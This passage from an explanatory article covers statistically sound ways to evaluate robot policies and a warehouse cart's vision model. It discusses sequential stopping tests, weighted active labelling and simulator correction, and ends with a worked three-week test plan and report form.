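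Ndzomga tested several ways of choosing tasks on agents that had not been used to make the choice. The best method ranked agents much as the full benchmark did, with an average rank correlation that stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. In the hardest case, where the new agents used an unfamiliar program, about 90% of pairs were still in the right order. Predictions of the full score were much less reliable. Their $R^2$ was 0.90 in the easiest test but fell to 0.65 with an unfamiliar program and 0.54 when a random fifth of the agents were held out. The method also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and one benchmark had only four.

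A small subset can therefore help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but it can't show whether an agent meets a pass mark. It can also miss new faults. Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy tasks, 40 medium ones and 20 hard ones, and an agent solves 95%, 60% and 10% of them, for a total of 64%. An update then introduces a fault that cuts success on the easy tasks to 80%. The full score falls to 58%, but the score on a subset of only the medium tasks stays at 60%. Failures on easy tasks may be the most important ones to find before a system goes into use.

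### Stopping when the result is clear

An ordinary significance test limits the chance of a false result only if testers check the results once, after a fixed number of trials. Robot trials produce results one at a time, so testers are tempted to keep checking and stop as soon as one robot pulls ahead, but every extra check raises the chance of a false result. The zero-failure rule has the same weakness. If testers restart the count after a failure and allow three attempts in all, a cart that fails on 1% of runs has a 14% chance of passing instead of 5%.

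In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed a test called STEP that lets testers check the results after every trial. The testers set a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the permitted 5% risk of a false result over all of them. It calculates in advance how many successes would justify stopping at each point. In one comparison, two versions of a towel-folding robot succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP and two other valid methods would have picked the winner after 17 to 23 trials of each version.

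Small differences in success rate take more trials to detect. A robot tasked with putting a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68 of 100 trials with few distracting objects and 59 of 100 with more, and no method could establish whether the difference was real. The researchers estimated that they would need to allow up to about 500 trials per condition to find out. Robotics papers often use 20 to 30 trials per policy, which is enough to detect only very large differences.

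A later method, N-SCORE, uses a rule simple enough to apply by hand. The testers start with a score $X$ of 1. After each pair of trials, in which the old robot scores $r_0$ and the new one $r_1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, they update it:

$$X\leftarrow X\,\big(1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\big)$$

They stop and declare the new robot better when $X$ reaches 1/0.05, or 20. With $\xi=0.5$, a pair that only the new robot completes multiplies $X$ by 1.5, and a pair that only the old robot completes halves it. Eight wins without a loss are enough to stop, but with one loss the new robot needs ten wins. N-SCORE also adjusts $\xi$ as results arrive, always before the next trial.

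The rule works for the same reason that gamblers can't beat a fair game. If the new robot is no better, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and a quantity like that has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. A robot that is no better therefore has at most a 5% chance of being declared the winner, however often the testers look at the results. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) instead states the guarantee as a 5% limit on the chance that a declared winner is no better than its rival, which doesn't follow from the paper's argument.

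They also found that partial credit saves trials. On five real tasks, with up to 50 trials per robot on each, they compared pass-or-fail scores with scores for the number of steps completed. Pass-or-fail scores settled two of the five comparisons and saved up to 25% of the trials, while partial credit settled four and saved about 45%. But partial credit also changes what the test measures. A cart that always breaks down 90% of the way to the bay scores 0.9, while one that delivers 80% of its pallets and never sets off with the rest scores 0.8, even though most warehouses would want the second cart.

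The number of comparisons grows quickly with more robots. Five robots make ten pairs, and if the testers divide the 5% risk equally, $X$ has to reach 200 for each pair instead of 20. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) lowers this threshold by passing a settled pair's share of the risk to the undecided pairs. It also gives more trials to robots that are hard to separate. It needed up to 50% fewer real trials than other rigorous methods. Testers can use simulator results to set the initial shares. If the simulator is wrong, they save fewer trials, but the limit on false rankings still holds as long as they set those shares before the first real trial.

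Stopping a test early leaves little evidence about rare failures. If a robot wins after 20 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

### Choosing which frames to label

The frames on which a model is least confident seem like the best ones to label, since it makes more mistakes on them. In the earlier example with average thresholded confidence, the cart's model was unsure about 12% of the second warehouse's frames and wrong on 79% of those. It was wrong on about 10% of the rest. Testers can measure the 12% on thousands of unlabelled frames, then combine the two error rates:

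$$\mathrm{Err}_Q\approx 0.12\,e_{\text{unsure}}+0.88\,e_{\text{confident}}$$

The table shows the margin of error for different ways of spending 400 labels.

| Method | Unsure frames | Confident frames | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | about 48 | about 352 | 3.8 points |
| Equal numbers, weighted | 200 | 200 | 3.7 points |
| Same proportions as in use, weighted | 48 | 352 | 3.0 points |
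| Best possible split, weighted | 63 | 337 | 3.0 points |

Using half the labels on unsure frames gains almost nothing here, because the confident frames make up most of the total and most of the uncertainty. Keeping the natural proportions and applying the weights is as good as the best split. A plain random sample would need about 610 labels to match it. Without the weights, the equal split would give an error of about 44% instead of 18%.

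Choosing cases carefully helps more when testers want to know where a system fails. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested a robot arm on three tasks, varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's position. They ran all 2,331 combinations, which took nearly 39 hours at about a minute each. They then used the results to work out how well a tester with only 100 trials could have done.

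Their method starts with 30 random trials and fits a model that predicts the robot's score in every other combination, along with how uncertain each prediction is. It picks the most informative combination to try next, adds the result and repeats. It typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the best predictions from 100 random trials. Random testing still did well, and some versions of the method did no better. The study assumed every trial took the same effort, so if a team needs ten minutes to move a camera, moving it constantly might cancel out the benefit of running fewer trials. The average score over trials chosen this way also doesn't estimate the robot's average performance, for the same reason that the unweighted 44% was wrong.

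### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Simulated runs are cheap but may be too easy or too hard. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct them with a small number of real runs. Testers draw a large set of situations at random, simulate them all, and also run $n$ of them for real. If $f_i$ is the simulated score for situation $i$ and $Y_i$ the real one, the estimate is

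$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of situations that they only simulate. Suppose the cart completes 92% of 760 simulated runs. In the 60 situations that the testers also try for real, it completes 90% in the simulator and 80% in the building. The simulator is therefore 10 points too generous, and the estimate is 82%. The 60 real runs alone gave 80% because they happened to be slightly harder than average.

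The number of real trials saved depends on how well the simulator predicts real scores in individual situations. If real and simulated scores have the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2(1-\rho)$ times the variance of the real scores. The correction therefore makes the estimate more precise only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. In the researchers' tests with a robot arm, the simulator saved just over 25% of the real trials when the correlation was 0.72 and just over 20% when it was 0.59. In a third test, the correlation was about zero and the simulator saved no trials.

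Cutting a quarter of the cart's 300 runs would save about six hours of testing. Building an accurate warehouse simulator would take far longer, so simulation makes sense only for a team that already has a simulator or expects to test many versions.

### A three-week plan

Suppose two people have three weeks to decide whether a cart may work in a new warehouse. They have one GPU, 400 labels and 300 cart runs. The claim about the loading bay in rain and fog is far beyond this budget. Its pass rule calls for 473 stop frames and 1,000 others in each of three conditions, or 4,419 labels. The team has to make a smaller claim:

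> In the indoor aisles of the new warehouse, under its normal lighting, the cart misses fewer than 1% of required stops and stops needlessly on fewer than 10% of runs. Its model gets more than 85% of frames right.

The cheapest tests that could end the project come first.

1. **Days 1 to 3.** The team writes down the claim and the pass marks, and the developers stop changing the model. The team mounts the cart's camera on trolleys that staff already push, at the height it has on the cart, and records at least 300 separate trips.
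2. **Day 3.** While the cameras record, the GPU runs the 75 corruption settings and the 4,000-query attack on labelled frames from the first warehouse. These tests have no pass mark. The team uses them to find weaknesses, such as glare, to look for in the new building.
3. **Days 4 and 5.** Two people label one randomly chosen frame from each of 300 trips. The model must get at least 266 right, which puts the lower end of the 95% range just above 85%.
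4. **Days 6 and 7.** The team sorts the mistakes and names the two most worrying conditions. It labels 50 fresh frames of each, choosing them by what they show and not by the model's answers. If the model gets fewer than 40 of the 50 right, the cart must stay out of that condition.
5. **Days 8 to 13.** The cart makes 299 runs, about 50 a day. In each, the testers create one reason to stop, such as a foam dummy that slides out from behind a shelf. They draw the type, place and moment by lot from a list that reflects the building. The 300th run is a spare, in case a flat battery or similar fault spoils one.
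6. **Days 14 and 15.** The team checks the recordings and writes the report.

The cart with 82% accuracy would get about 246 of the 300 frames right and fail in the first week, before anyone had spent 50 working hours on cart runs. A cart that often misses stops would also fail quickly in the second week. If it misses 5% of them, the first miss comes after 20 runs on average. Stopping at the first miss is valid here because it can only lead to rejection.

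Any of these results would stop deployment:

- The model gets fewer than 266 of the 300 random frames right.
- The model fails in a named condition, and the operators can't keep the cart away from it.
- The cart misses a single stop in the 299 runs.
- The cart stops needlessly on more than 20 of the 299 runs.

The cart has to pass every mark, so if any part of the claim is false, it has at most about a 5% chance of approval. If it misses a stop on run 140 and the developers repair it, the remaining 160 runs can show only that the repaired version misses fewer than about 1.9% of stops. The 1% limit applies to all stops taken together. If a fifth of them involve the new forklift, the team has about 60 such runs, which can show only that the cart misses fewer than 5% of those stops.

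The team drops the loading bay because it can't afford the labels, so the operators must keep the cart out of it. It also drops randomised smoothing. The test takes only seven hours, but a cart that classified 100 noisy copies of every frame could handle only 20 frames a second, even with this GPU. The team drops the adaptive attack too, since the model has no special defence to break. If an opponent is plausible, the team should instead replace some of the staged events with taped signs and printed clothing, and ask a security specialist to check the link between camera and model. Tests on blurred frames and attack scores both predict accuracy in a new setting poorly, so neither could replace the labels from the new building.

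A report on all this fits on one page. The entries below are for an invented model that did better than the first one.

| Line on the form | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | Cart model version 2.3, unchanged since day 1 |
| Claim and pass marks | As written on day 1 |
| Source of the frames | 300 trips in the new warehouse, one random frame from each |
| Who decided the right answers | Two shift leaders, with a third for 11 disagreements |
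| Accuracy in the new warehouse | 274 of 300, or 91% (88% to 95%); pass mark 266 |
| Named conditions | New forklift, 45 of 50; person kneeling, 37 of 50; pass mark 40 |
| Missed stops | 0 of 299 runs; under 1% with 95% confidence |
| Needless stops | 12 of 299 runs; limit 20 |
| Results without a pass mark | Accuracy for each corruption and severity; accuracy under attack, with the norm, ε and number of queries |
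| Spoiled runs | One, flat battery, repeated |
| Not tested | Loading bay, rain, fog, power cuts, deliberate attacks on site |
| Decision | Approved, except in aisles where staff kneel to fill low shelves |
| Test again if | The model, camera, lighting, floor or types of vehicle change |
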